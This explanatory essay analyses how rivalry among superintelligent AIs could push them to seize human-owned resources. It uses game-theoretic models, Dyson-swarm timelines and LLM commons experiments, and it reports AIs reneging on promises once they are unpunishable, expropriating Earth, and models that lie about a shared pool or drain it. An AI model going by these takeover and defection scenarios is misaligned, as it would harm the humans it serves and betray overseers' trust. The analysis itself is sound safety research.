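# Competition among Earth's own AI systems for the resources of the solar system, and what it means for humans

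## Why it matters to humans whether a superintelligence is in a hurry

A superintelligence is an AI system far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. Nobody has built one. Much of the writing on the danger from superintelligence is about a single system that nobody is strong enough to oppose, and whether its goals would leave any room for people. But several superintelligent systems from Earth could compete for the same land, energy and metals, first on this planet and then across the solar system. Humans would own or live on some of the resources these systems were competing for, and could not keep them by force.

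How humans fare in that competition depends partly on how long the competitors can wait. The Sun will shine for billions of years more and Earth is a very small part of the solar system, so an AI system that controlled everything else could leave the planet to its inhabitants for a long time and lose very little. A system that may lose its position to a competitor next year is less able to be generous. It might take the planet's iron and sunlight now, without any ill will, only because it may not get the chance later.

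A *rival* is an AI system, or a state, company or other group acting through AI, that competes with others that also began on Earth. A *sole owner* is an AI, or a united group, that controls the solar system's resources and has no competitor able to contest them. A *multipolar* world contains several actors of comparable power, none of which can overrule the rest. *Haste* means claiming or using resources sooner than a sole owner with the same goals would. *Expropriation* means taking what humans own or depend on without their consent, including by making Earth unliveable as a side effect. An AI that would dismantle Earth on its first day even if it had no rivals is expropriating humans without being hasty in this sense, so peace among the AIs would not help those humans.

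### What would hold a superintelligence to a bargain

People mostly keep agreements because they can be punished for breaking them, by a court or by customers who go elsewhere. *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, an essay by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), considers a bargain in which humans let a young AI system grow into a superintelligence, and in exchange it agrees to spend a significant fraction of the universe's resources on a future that humans would consider wonderful. The researchers expect the system to renege, because nobody could punish it once it had grown up. They also doubt that training would give it anything like human honour, which they regard as a quirk of our evolution. They compare the bargain to the treaties between European colonists and Native Americans. The colonists broke some of these once the tribes could no longer resist, because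 they believed they were by then "on the last round of the game", with no later round in which the other side could punish them for cheating.

Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, also considers an AI that humans cannot punish, but he reaches a milder conclusion because his AI still benefits from what humans will produce in later years. In his running example, the AI seeks zinc that humans own. If it takes the whole stock, the owners lose the motive to produce more, and perhaps the means. If it takes only part, they keep producing, and it can take another share every year.

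The choice depends on three gains and on the AI's patience. S is the one-time gain from seizing everything, T is the gain per period from restraint, and s is the gain per period after a seizure, when little is left to take. S is the largest and s the smallest. Patience is measured by the *discount factor* δ, the weight between 0 and 1 that the AI gives to a benefit one period later. An AI with a δ of 0.9 values 10 units next year as much as 9 units today, and 10 units the year after as much as 8.1. The closer δ is to 1, the more patient the AI. A gain of T every period forever is worth T/(1 − δ) today.

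Restraint pays if its total value is at least as large as that of seizing:

T/(1 − δ) ≥ S + δs/(1 − δ)

Multiplying both sides by (1 − δ) and collecting terms gives the patience condition:

δ ≥ (S − T)/(S − s)

If S = 10, T = 6 and s = 2, the threshold is (10 − 6)/(10 − 2), or 0.5. An AI that holds back gets 6 units instead of 10 in the first period, and 6 instead of 2 in every period after that. With a discount factor of exactly 0.5, it is indifferent because restraint and seizure are both worth 12. At 0.9, restraint is worth 60 and seizure 28. At 0.3, restraint is worth about 8.6 and seizure about 10.9, so the AI seizes.

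An AI's patience helps humans only if T is larger than s. If the two are equal, the threshold is 1, and no discount factor below 1 can meet it. An AI that gains nothing from sparing people will not spare them, however long its horizon. The two sources disagree about whether T is larger than s. Thompson argues that human labour would stay worth having even for an AI that does everything better, because the AI's own effort has more valuable uses, such as interstellar engineering, than digging zinc. *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, by MIRI researchers, argues that a superintelligence would have no practical reason to spend resources on humans at all, which amounts to saying that T is no larger than s.

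Thompson's argument, which economists call comparative advantage, is the weaker one over the long run. It shows that the AI and the humans can both gain from trade, but not that the AI gains more from trading with humans than from putting its own machines on the land they occupy. T can include more than zinc, however. A faint preference for leaving people alone would count too, and would be enough to make a very patient AI hold back. With S = 10, s = 2 and T = 2.1, the threshold discount factor is 0.9875, so an AI with a discount factor of 0.99 still holds back.

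### How a rival makes a patient actor behave impatiently

Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient because it has no natural lifespan. Somebody can always restore it from a backup, so nearly all of its existence lies ahead of it, and it should weigh the future far more heavily than a human does. That seems right for an AI whose main threat is hardware failure, but a backup helps much less against a competitor that can seize every machine the copy would run on.

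The course slides *Infinitely Repeated Games*, by Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, give two equivalent readings of a discount factor. Either the agent cares more about the near term than the long term, or it cares about the future as much as the present but the game may end in any round, with probability one minus the discount factor. So impatience can be a preference or a sensible response to danger.

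An observer could not tell from a hurried agent's behaviour alone whether it prefers to have things sooner or expects to lose them if it waits. Similarly, a tenant farmer who picks his fruit green may like it that way, or he may expect the landlord to evict him before it ripens. A longer lease would change his behaviour only if he was picking early because he expected eviction.

Both kinds of impatience can act on the same AI. Suppose it has a discount factor of δ and faces a rival that may, with probability h in each period, end both of its future streams: the T that it would earn by restraint and the s that it would earn after seizing. A gain next period now counts for δ multiplied by (1 − h), the chance that the AI is still there to receive it. The condition becomes:

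δ(1 − h) ≥ (S − T)/(S − s)

With the threshold at 0.5, an AI with a discount factor of 0.99 fails the test once h exceeds about 0.495. At that level of danger, it can expect to last about two periods. Its values have not changed, and it would show restraint again if the rival disappeared.

How high the hazard must be to endanger humans depends heavily on T, and for some values of T it is less than one half per period. The figures below keep S = 10, s = 2 and a discount factor of 0.99.

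| Gain per period from restraint (T) | Patience threshold | Largest h at which restraint still pays |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.5 | 0.495 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.242 |
| 3 | 0.875 | 0.116 |
| 2.1 | 0.9875 | 0.0025 |
| 2 | 1 | restraint never pays |

If restraint brings in 2.1 per period and a seizure would bring in 2 per period afterward, a sole owner would still leave the humans alone, but a danger of just a quarter of one percent per period would reverse that. The numbers are invented, but the pattern holds for any S and s. The less an AI gains from sparing people, the more their safety depends on its having no serious competitor. Anyone who thinks humans would have little to offer a superintelligence, but hopes it would spare them because it would give up little by doing so, should therefore worry about rivalry more than Thompson needs to.

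The same calculation applies to human rulers. In *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development*, Olson (1993) argued that an autocrat who expects a long reign lives off taxes and wants his subjects to prosper, while one who only wants to get through the next year gains by confiscating any asset worth more than the tax it yields in that year. If a farm is worth 100 and yields 20 a year in tax, a ruler with three years left does better to take it, since he would collect only 60 in tax, while a ruler with ten years left does better to tax it. Olson found the historical examples of confiscation, repudiated loans and debased coinage "almost beyond counting", and he remarked that subjects who wished their king a long life had good reason to mean it.

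These examples illustrate a theory but don't test it statistically. The comparison also makes the AI case look better than it is, because kings depended on their subjects for food. Their T was far above their s, yet they still confiscated property when their hold on power was weak.

The formula treats h as independent of what the AI does, but the AI's own choice may change it. Seizing human resources could make the AI stronger and so lower the danger from its rival, which would make seizure more tempting than the formula implies. It could also provoke other AIs and raise the danger.

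The result also depends on the length of a period. If the periods in the first example are years and each is divided into twelve months, the monthly gains T and s shrink to a twelfth of their yearly values, but an AI that can seize everything at once still gets the full 10. The largest tolerable hazard is then about 3.3 percent a month, or roughly 33 percent over a year, compared with 49.5 percent in the yearly version. So 0.495 is not a real-world danger threshold.

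Insecurity does not always produce haste, either. *Ownership Risk, Investment, and the Use of Natural Resources* (Deacon and Bohn, 2000) builds an index of how secure ownership is in different countries, based on the type of government and the amount of political violence. Insecurity had a large effect on how countries used their forests and petroleum, but it did not always speed up extraction, probably because some resources need investment before they yield anything. An owner who may lose an oil field next year has little reason to drill in it. Similarly, if an AI would need years of construction to turn human land into something useful, the danger from its rival would reduce S as well as T and s, making seizure somewhat less appealing.

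### Distant aliens and rivals at home

Two kinds of competitor could put a superintelligence under this pressure. One is an alien civilization spreading towards the same stars, as in *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson, 1998), where an unclaimed star system goes to whoever lands first. The other is a second AI on Earth, competing for the same asteroids and sunlight and close enough to attack.

Rivalry among Earth's superintelligences might create haste even if they are patient. In the usual theory of repeated dealings, patience supports cooperation, because an actor that values the future has more to lose from a breakdown. But patience can also worsen conflict, because a victory today pays off in all later periods, which gives patient opponents more to fight over. *Can the shadow of the future harm cooperation?* (Skaperdas and Syropoulos, 1996) presents a model of conflict over time in which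 waste rises with the weight the agents put on the future and with the potential growth of resources. *Conflict, settlement, and the shadow of the future* (McBride and Skaperdas, 2014) tested a related theory in a laboratory and found, as predicted, that open conflict became more likely as the future became more important.

Laboratory subjects are very different from superintelligences, but the result is a reason not to assume that patience makes a superintelligence safe. The same patience that makes a sole owner safe to live with could make rivals fight harder, which would increase h for each of them.

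Haste might also push an AI to seek a deal with humans. *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises* describes a laboratory and its AI who know that a reckless developer is two months away from a superintelligence that would destroy them both. This threat makes the AI badly want a deal with its makers, although the MIRI researchers think the deal fails because humans cannot check whether the AI would honour it after growing stronger. Whether haste harms people therefore depends on what they own and on what they can do for a competitor that is short of time.

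A *settlement* is any end to the rivalry, whether one side wins, the sides strike a bargain, or they merge into a single actor. If the hurry comes from h, a settlement should end it, and the AI with a discount factor of 0.99 should again act as patiently as that factor implies. An AI that is impatient by preference would stay in a hurry. Hanson (2008) gives some support to the hope that a settlement would end the hurry. He argues that whether our descendants strip their surroundings as fast as possible or use them sparingly depends on how strongly they coordinate, and any lasting settlement is a form of coordination.

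Two things could still go wrong for humans. The actor that emerges from the settlement may gain less from sparing them than the rivals did, so that T falls along with h. The settlement may also come only after the rivals have taken what they needed from Earth.

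## What a delay costs a sole owner, a civilization facing aliens, and an AI with a rival at home

The Sun radiates about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, and a little under half a billionth of that falls on Earth. An AI could surround the Sun with collectors, leave a gap for the sunlight that reaches Earth, and still capture almost all of the energy.

Earth holds a much larger share of the rock, roughly half the mass of the four rocky planets. It is about 18 times as heavy as Mercury, which has a mass of 3.3 × 10²³ kilograms. All the asteroids together have less than one percent of Mercury's mass. An AI that wanted as much iron and silicon as possible would give up a lot by sparing Earth, while one that mainly wanted sunlight could get by with Mercury.

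### How fast an AI could collect the Sun's output

*Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) describes a plan to take Mercury apart and turn it into a *Dyson swarm*, a very large number of solar collectors orbiting the Sun. Half of the planet's mass, spread over a sphere as wide as Mercury's orbit, comes to 3.92 kilograms per square metre, enough for a sheet of iron half a millimetre thick.

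The project starts with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury. Machines use the power to mine rock, throw it into space and make it into solar collectors. The collectors beam power back to the planet, which speeds up the mining. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that a third of the sunlight ends up as usable power, that a tenth of that power goes into lifting material, that half of the material is suitable for collectors, and that turning it into working collectors takes five years. On those assumptions, Mercury would be gone in 31 years and 85 days, with most of the mass leaving in the last four years.

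A rough calculation shows why this goes so quickly. Sunlight at Mercury's distance delivers about 9,000 watts per square metre, of which about 300 go into lifting after losses. Raising a kilogram off Mercury takes about 9 million joules, so one square metre of collector can lift about 5,300 kilograms in five years. Half of that is enough to build some 670 more square metres. After six five-year rounds, the first square kilometre would have grown to nearly 10¹⁷ square kilometres, more than the roughly 4 × 10¹⁶ needed for the whole sphere.

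Averaged over the 31 years, the collecting area doubles about every seven months. The *doubling time* of an actor's industry affects the timetable much more than the size of its first factory. Growing from 10⁹ kilograms of equipment (a million tonnes) to 10²³ kilograms takes about 46 doublings. At one doubling every seven months, that takes 27 years, and at one a month, just under four. Hanson's *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* extrapolates from past jumps in economic growth to a future economy that doubles every two weeks. At that rate, the same growth would take less than two years.

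Heat is a serious problem for the fast versions. Lifting most of Mercury in four years takes around 10²² watts, and by Armstrong and Sandberg's figures the machines use nine times as much power for everything else. If only one percent of that other power turned into heat on the planet, the surface would have to reach about 4,000 kelvin to radiate it away, well above the boiling point of iron. Armstrong and Sandberg mention that the core would be difficult to cool, but their timetable does not allow for this difficulty.

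So 31 years is probably too short for the whole planet, but an AI may not need all of it. Armstrong and Sandberg think the most likely collector is a film about a thousandth of a millimetre thick, held up by struts. The film for a complete sphere would weigh about 3 × 10²⁰ kilograms, a thousandth of Mercury's mass and less than the asteroids contain. An AI could spread out the heat by mining many small, cold bodies at once. Building a swarm in decades seems plausible, and a few years is possible if machines can copy themselves very fast, but nobody has built a machine that could test either estimate.

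### One year's delay when nobody else is near

A sole owner loses an enormous amount, in absolute terms, by waiting. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimated that each second's delay in settling our local supercluster of galaxies forgoes the potential for about a hundred trillion human lives, even if people remain biological. He still recommended putting safety ahead of speed, because galaxies last for billions of years and a small improvement in the odds of ever settling them is worth more than an early start. On his figures, cutting the risk of an existential catastrophe by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than ten million years.

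Delay also puts more distant galaxies permanently out of reach, because space is expanding. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, calls the part of the universe that we could still influence the "affectable universe". Ord (2020), in *The Precipice*, estimates that it shrinks by only about one part in five billion each year. At that rate, losing one percent takes about 50 million years.

These figures describe an owner's physical losses from waiting. An AI with a discount factor of 0.99 per year would count a year's delay to all its plans as a one percent loss, which is 50 million times Ord's figure. This impatience would come from the AI's preferences, and the size of the universe would not reduce it.

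But a sole owner can spare humans without delaying all its plans. It can build its swarm at once and leave Earth out, giving up half a billionth of the sunlight and whatever it would have made from Earth's rock. Leaving land or electricity to humans might slow its growth only at the very beginning, while its factories are still on Earth. Even then, an AI as patient as Bostrom's argument recommends would lose almost nothing by growing more slowly for a few years.

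The possibility of aliens makes delay more harmful, though not by much. In *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (2021), Hanson and three co-authors try to explain why humans seem to have appeared early in the history of the universe. They propose that "grabby" civilizations, which expand fast, last long and visibly change the space they occupy, would eventually fill the universe. A young species like ours could then find itself in an empty region only if it appeared before they arrived. The model's three parameters are how quickly the chance of such a civilization appearing rises with time, how common these civilizations are, and how fast they expand. From these, Hanson and his co-authors estimate that our descendants could meet one in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years.

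In a simple version of the race, both civilizations expand at the same speed and would meet in a billion years. If ours starts a year late, the aliens advance during that year, and the frontiers meet half a year's travel closer to us. Our region's radius shrinks by one part in two billion and its volume by three times that, or about 1.5 parts in a billion. Over the whole range of meeting dates, the loss is about 4 to 40 times Ord's figure, but still less than one part in a hundred million.

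Expecting aliens can even be a reason to wait, because a faster probe launched later can overtake an earlier one. Sandberg (2018), in *Space races*, calculates that over a billion light-years, a year's delay is worthwhile if it makes the probe faster by one billionth of the speed of light. An AI worried about aliens should therefore spend time on better engines before it leaves.

An AI whose only competitors were distant aliens would not need Earth to power the launch either. The six hours in Armstrong and Sandberg's title are how long a completed swarm would take to gather enough energy to send fusion-powered probes to every galaxy within their reach, about 760 million of them, if the self-copying part of each probe weighed only 30 grams. Adding the sunlight that falls on Earth would shorten those six hours by about ten microseconds. If that part weighed 500 tonnes, gathering the energy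 would take more than 11,000 years, but Earth's sunlight would still save only a few minutes. The AI would spare humans if it gave their survival even a tiny weight.

### One year's delay with a rival nearby

An AI with a rival on Earth competes with it for the same rock and sunlight over the few years or decades before they are all claimed. Suppose two AIs start at the same size, each doubles its industry every month, and each keeps whatever it takes first. If one pauses for a month, it resumes at half its rival's size and ends up with a third of the solar system instead of half. If it pauses for a year, it ends up with about one part in four thousand.

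The loss depends on how many doublings fit into the delay. If both industries doubled only every fifteen years, about the rate Hanson gives for the modern economy, pausing for a year would reduce an AI's share from 50 percent to just under 49. That is much less frightening, but the AI would still lose about two percent of what it would have had, more than ten million times the proportional loss from starting a year late against aliens a billion years away.

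The comparison assumes that the two AIs neither attack each other nor make a deal. Attacks and deals are both far easier within the solar system than across the distances between civilizations. A radio message from Earth reaches Mercury in minutes and Neptune in about four hours, so rivals in the solar system can watch, threaten and bargain with each other almost continuously. Distant aliens can do none of this before their frontier arrives. A home rival is therefore a much stronger reason for haste, but an AI could also agree with that rival to slow down, which it could not do with distant aliens.

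What happens in the solar system may also decide who gets everything beyond it. Sandberg considers two groups that start from the same place at the same time and race for the surrounding universe. If each can see what the other is doing, the group with more resources wins every target by sending probes of the same mass to the same destinations and using its extra energy to make them slightly faster. The poorer group could send fewer, faster probes to a handful of places, but the richer group can see this and do the same.

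A large enough lead in resources can make up for a late start. In one of Sandberg's examples, a group with 80 percent of a solar system's resources heads straight for a destination 200 light-years away at 83 percent of the speed of light and arrives after 240 years. Its competitor, which can reach only 55 percent of the speed of light, would need 361 years. But if the competitor first gathers resources from nearby stars, it can travel faster and arrive after 214 years in total. The richer group could have prevented this by claiming the nearby stars itself.

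This makes a share of the solar system worth more than its own energy and metals, because an AI that falls behind at home may also lose nearly all the galaxies it could have reached. But Sandberg's result depends on each side seeing the other's launches and on both having reached the same technology. If probes can leave in secret, or if they all hit the same speed limit, the poorer group keeps some chance. He also assumes that nobody takes a star system another group has already claimed, because the owner could destroy the resources rather than hand them over. That assumption is harder to defend inside the solar system, where an attacker might arrive before the owner could destroy anything.

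### Why Hanson's race needs no aliens

*Burning the Cosmic Commons* is the best-known argument that competition for space would waste most of it. Hanson wrote it partly to explain why we see no aliens, but he leaves out collisions with colonists from other origins, and the competitors can all descend from one civilization. The argument would therefore apply even if Earth were the only inhabited planet, as long as our descendants stopped coordinating with each other.

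He imagines space as a desert with oases, such as stars. A seed, a probe that can build a colony, lands at an unoccupied oasis and grows. The colony later launches its own seeds, most of which fail on the way because of breakdowns, dust or cosmic rays. Nobody can enforce a claim to an unreached oasis, so it goes to the first seed that lands. Colonies have different values, which they pass on to their descendants.

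Let R be the resources that a colony has gathered when it launches, C the cost of one seed, and A the number of seeds it must launch for one to survive the trip. At the front of the expansion, where nearly all the oases ahead are free, the average number of new colonies that each colony founds is

G = R/(C × A)

Suppose G is 2 at the front. A colony there could launch a little earlier, with fewer resources, or send its seeds a little further, at greater risk. Either choice lowers G, but as long as G stays above 1, the colony's descendants still multiply, and they pull ahead of everyone else to become the new front. Some of them can then do the same, until G has fallen to 1. At that point, a colony that gathers enough resources to launch a million seeds launches them all, and on average one founds a colony.

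Hanson's front therefore moves at the highest average speed that colonists can sustain, which leaves them no resources for anything else. A colony that kept some resources for the comfort of its inhabitants would fall behind, and its descendants would still try to catch up, because they have inherited values that favour doing so. Colonists use whatever yields a quick return and leave the rest. Hanson suggests that capturing most of a star's light may take them too long.

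One of his results is that if seeds face a constant risk of loss per unit of distance, colonists do best to stay at an oasis until growth there starts to slow. For our solar system, this means that expansion to the stars should begin in earnest only after the local boom is over. The empty galaxies would therefore do little at first to relieve the pressure on Earth, because competitors could still grow faster at home than by leaving.

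### How much the fastest expanders gain

The argument holds only if there are many generations of colonies and if using more resources keeps increasing speed. Both conditions are doubtful. Armstrong and Sandberg's probes fly directly to distant galaxies, and two or three generations are enough to reach every star we could ever reach. Selection would have little effect over so few generations. Armstrong and Sandberg also calculate that even at 99 percent of the speed of light, sending about 40 probes to each galaxy would make it very likely that at least one arrived. In *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, Hanson instead assumes that no seed can reliably cross a million light-years in one voyage. So this part of the disagreement is mostly about engineering and interstellar dust.

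Speed also gets expensive near the speed of light. Sandberg supposes that a group turns a fraction f of its material into probes and converts the rest perfectly into energy to launch them. The speed v of the probes, as a share of the speed of light c, is

v/c = √(1 − f²)

If 60 percent of the material goes into probes, they travel at 0.8c. At 28 percent they travel at 0.96c, and at 14 percent they travel at 0.99c. The last step halves the number of probes and adds 0.03c. Dust and radiation eventually set a maximum speed, beyond which more energy doesn't help. One solar system could still send thousands of tonnes of probes towards every star in the reachable universe at about 0.96c, so a civilization can get close to the maximum without burning much of the resources it hopes to win.

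A civilization with other aims can also imitate the fastest expanders by sending equally fast probes with an added instruction to start building something worthwhile once no free galaxies are left. The instruction might slow a probe by one part in a trillion, which would leave it a hundredth of a light-year behind after ten billion light-years. Even that lag would eventually matter in an infinite universe, but in ours the expansion of space ends the race after some billions of light-years, long before the lag becomes significant.

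Hanson's 2008 chapter similarly allows that colonists can divert a tiny fraction of their resources to staying put and still remain competitive at the front for a long time. The regions behind the front would then fill with lively, well-developed settlements. Whether most of the universe ends up as ash depends on whether at least a few colonists are patient enough to do this.

The race remains wasteful where spending more always buys a larger share. Suppose that two groups each own half of one galaxy and compete for a second, which they divide in proportion to what they spend. If a group spends a and its opponent spends b, it ends up with

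½ − a + a/(a + b)

Each group gains by spending more until each spends a quarter of a galaxy, half of what it owns. Each ends up with three quarters of a galaxy, whereas dividing the second galaxy by agreement would have left each with a whole one. Sandberg recognizes a similar case, in which all probes travel at the maximum speed and extra probes are like lottery tickets that a group may keep buying. He also warns that groups that separate without good ground rules may be unable to agree on any later, and that using resources too early could waste nearly all of their potential value. So the wildfire could still happen, although his results show that it is avoidable.

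### Selection inside one solar system

Selection requires variety, traits that persist from one generation to the next, and enough generations for some variants to spread. Even within the solar system, there could be many generations. If each doubling of an AI's industry counts as one generation of self-copying machines, growth from 10⁹ to 10²³ kilograms takes about 46 generations. If one percent of the machines start with a variation that makes them double ten percent faster, they would make up about a fifth of the total by the end. This requires the variation to exist at the start and nobody to remove it for the whole period.

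An AI that owns the machines can compare copies and correct errors, so new variations should be much rarer than mutations in living things. It can also shut down a factory that starts to pursue goals of its own. Hanson thinks that while growth near Earth is still fast, later and richer expeditions could overrun colonists who break the rules. In his account, the colonists at the frontier escape control only when they are so far away, and growth at home is so slow, that threats and rewards can no longer reach them. By contrast, a radio signal can travel between any two of the Sun's planets within hours.

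Evolution over many generations is therefore a weak explanation for haste inside the solar system, at least within each AI's own territory. It applies better to competition between the AIs, which may have started with different goals and have no owner above them to correct the faster one. But even there, haste can win out in a single round, because an AI that understands the race can choose to hurry immediately rather than be replaced by a hastier competitor. This requires only one part of Hanson's argument, the rule that whoever arrives first keeps what it finds.

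It matters a great deal for humans which of these processes causes the hurry. The selection Hanson describes leaves colonists who prefer to hurry and would keep racing even if their competitors disappeared, while an AI that hurries only because it fears a rival could slow down once its share was safe.

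## How unowned resources make rivals claim too early

Economists use the term *first possession* for the rule that an unowned thing belongs to whoever takes it first. Lueck (1995), in *The Rule of First Possession and the Design of the Law*, argued that the rule's effects depend on whether the taker owns the whole stock of a resource or only the part taken. A fisherman owns the fish in his net but not the shoal, so he has a reason to catch fish before others do. A settler who owns a field also owns its later harvests, so he has little reason to exhaust the soil but a strong reason to get to the field first.

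Rival AIs in the solar system could face either situation. If several mine the same asteroid and none can keep the others off, they are in the fishermen's position. An AI that can take and defend a whole asteroid is in the settler's.

### Several users drawing on one stock

*The Great Fish War* (Levhari and Mirman, 1980) models two countries that fish the same waters. Each knows that both catches affect how many fish are left. The version below allows any number of users, n, and leaves out regrowth, so the stock behaves like a deposit of metal.

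Suppose that every user has the same discount factor δ and logarithmic utility, which means that each doubling of what it uses in a period adds the same amount of satisfaction. A stock that is one percent larger then allows one percent more use in every later period, so a user values a stock of x at ln(x)/(1 − δ), plus a constant. If it takes c now and the stock left after everyone's use is y, the last unit it takes is worth 1/c today and costs it δ/((1 − δ)y) in the future. It stops taking more when the two are equal, which gives

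y = δc/(1 − δ)

If each user takes the same fraction f of the stock, then c = fx and y = (1 − nf)x. Solving for f gives

f = (1 − δ)/(n(1 − δ) + δ)

With a discount factor of 0.99, a sole owner uses 1 percent of the stock per period and still has half of it after 69 periods. Two rivals together use about 2 percent per period and halve the stock in 35 periods. Ten rivals together use about 9 percent and halve it in seven.

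Each of the ten rivals takes 0.92 percent of the stock each period, slightly less than the 1 percent a sole owner would take. They use up the stock quickly because there are ten of them and each plans as if it were provisioning only itself. Two rivals following a joint plan would each take half a percent. If they compete instead, each ends up as badly off as if it had followed that plan with 26 percent less to use in every period. For ten rivals, the equivalent loss is more than 99 percent, although this figure depends heavily on logarithmic utility, under which a nearly empty stock is a disaster.

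Rivalry changes the behaviour of patient actors most. With a discount factor of 0.5, a sole owner uses half the stock in the first period and two rivals together use two thirds, an increase of only a third. With a discount factor of 0.99, for more patient actors, a second user nearly doubles that share. The increase is smaller for impatient actors because a sole owner would have used up most of the stock soon anyway.

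The formula assumes that users look only at how much is left and not at how the others have behaved. Cave (1987), in *Long-Term Competition in a Dynamic Game*, studied the same fish war with users who remember past behavior, and gave conditions under which they can reach an efficient outcome. In the example with two rivals, each could threaten to go back to fast use if the other cheated. A cheater would roughly double its use for one period and then suffer the 26 percent loss in all later ones, so the threat should be more than enough to deter cheating. The threat works only if each rival can see what the other takes and expects to be around long enough for the later losses to matter.

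New users can also join. *Original Assignment of Private Property* (Bouckaert, 1999) describes a river in a dry region, where drawing water costs each user 10 and the average return falls as more people come. Total profit is largest, at 2,500, with fifty users. But newcomers consider only their own return, so people keep coming until there are ninety users and the profit is zero. An agreement among today's AIs to use a deposit slowly could fail in the same way if new AIs were free to start mining it.

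### Language models with a shared pool

The best-known test of whether language models restrain themselves in a simulated commons is GovSim, from *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024). Five copies of one model share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they choose their catches privately, see what everyone took, and talk. The remaining fish then double, up to the 100-ton limit, so the group can take 50 tons a month indefinitely. If the stock falls below 5 tons, the fishing ends. Two other versions, with a pasture and a polluted river, use the same arithmetic.

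Most of the fifteen models failed, several of them in the first month. GPT-4o did best, and its groups lasted the full twelve months in 53.3 percent of runs. When a newcomer joined with instructions to care only about its own profit, the figure fell to 33.3 percent. Groups did better when they could talk and when their instructions explained what would happen if everyone took too much. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) used the same design, with five copies of one model and a similar warning.

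Borah (2026), in *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, gave one agent more power than the others. Four copies of a model draw on a pool of 120 dollars for up to twelve rounds, and whatever they leave after each round doubles, up to a maximum of 120 dollars. In the version with equals, all four choose at once and may take up to 30 dollars each. In the second version, a "boss" has the same limit but chooses last, after seeing what the others took. In the third, a "king" also chooses last and may take everything that remains. In the fourth, the king also tells the others the size of the pool and may lie about it.

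Borah tested eleven models. For six of them, the table gives the percentage of five runs in which the pool lasted all twelve rounds.

| Model | Four equals | Boss | King | King who may lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100 | 100 | 100 | 60 |
| GPT-5 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| o3 | 100 | 40 | 40 | 20 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| o4-mini | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

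Borah's game is easier than the earlier GovSim, so the high scores among equals do not prove that the models have improved since GovSim. An agent that takes 3 dollars earns one point. If it leaves them in the pool, every agent, including that one, earns three quarters of a point, so it gives up only a quarter of a point in that round by holding back.

The kings' behaviour is harder to justify. With 60 dollars left, a king earns 20 points by taking everything, which ends the game, or 15 by taking nothing, which lets the pool refill completely for the next round. Even a selfish king should usually wait, but GPT-4o-mini as king took on average 96 percent of what the others had left. In surviving runs with GPT-4o and o3, the king took little in the early rounds and a large share only in the last, when it had no future income to protect.

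*Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) compares what newer models do with what patient, selfish users would do. Four copies of GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite or Grok-4.3 shared an energy reserve that regrew. Each copy was told to keep its own electricity running, and the copies could not communicate. All three models preserved the reserve when demand did not exceed its fastest rate of regrowth. When demand exceeded that rate by 10 or 20 percent, they ran the reserve down, although they could have cut some of their use. At 20 percent, it fell below its most productive level within five to seven rounds.

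Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated that selfish users with a discount factor of 0.95 would have sustained the reserve. The models therefore drew on it faster than rivalry alone would justify, which looks more like short-sightedness than strategy. A superintelligence might not make that mistake, but it would still have reason to hurry, as users who calculate correctly do in Levhari and Mirman's model.

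Agents that can make rules do not always pass the ones that would save the group. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), five agents manage a fishery and vote on laws they write as short computer programs. A law can fine large catches, move fish between agents or expel a member. In the harshest version, the fishery cannot feed all five. The agents readily drafted laws to expel somebody but almost never passed them, even when an expulsion would have saved the rest.

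GovSim, Borah's game and the energy experiment all used copies of a single model within each group. Rivals with different goals would probably find restraint harder. The experiments also don't test a race for permanent claims, because agents can't gain ownership of the resources they leave in the pool.

### The race to make a permanent claim

An owner who can defend a whole asteroid doesn't need to mine it quickly, since what he leaves in the rock is still his, but he has to claim it before anyone else does. The economist Yoram Barzel analysed this kind of race in 1968 for inventions, where a firm may develop a product too early so that a competitor doesn't develop it first.

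Suppose an asteroid is worth 100 to whoever claims it, and claiming it today would cost 400. The cost halves every year as industry grows, so it is 200 after one year, 100 after two and 50 after three.

A sole owner with a discount rate of 1 percent a year can wait for the cost of claiming the asteroid to fall. After seven years, that cost is about 3.1. Waiting another year would save the owner about 1.6 and lose about 1 by delaying a profit of 97, so the owner waits. After eight years, waiting another year would save only 0.8 and still lose about 1. The owner therefore claims the asteroid after roughly eight years and keeps more than 98 of the 100 it is worth.

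Two equal rivals cannot wait that long. If one plans to claim the asteroid in year eight, the other can take it in year seven, which gives the first a reason to move in year six. This continues until year two, when claiming the asteroid takes resources worth exactly as much as the claim. The winner gains nothing and has used more than sixty times the resources a sole owner would have used. The asteroid is unchanged, but the machines, fuel and energy used to claim it early are wasted.

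Now suppose one AI is ahead and its nearest rival would have to pay twice as much. The rival breaks even in year three, so the leader claims the asteroid just before then, pays about 50 and keeps about 50. Because costs halve every year, paying double is the same as being one year behind. An actor's *lead* is the amount of time it is ahead of its nearest rival.

| Lead over the nearest rival | Rival's cost as a multiple of the leader's | Year of the claim | Value the leader keeps |
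|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 6 months | 1.4 | 2.5 | 29 |
| 1 year | 2 | 3 | 50 |
| 2 years | 4 | 4 | 75 |
| 3 years | 8 | 5 | 88 |
| 6.1 years or more | 70 or more | 8.1 | 99 |

How early a leader claims a resource depends only on how far behind its nearest rival is. With a lead of a little over six years, it can behave like a sole owner. Ten more rivals further behind would not change its timing. With the shared stock, by contrast, each additional user speeds up depletion. Bouckaert makes the same point about claims, arguing that only the gap between the claimants with the lowest costs matters.

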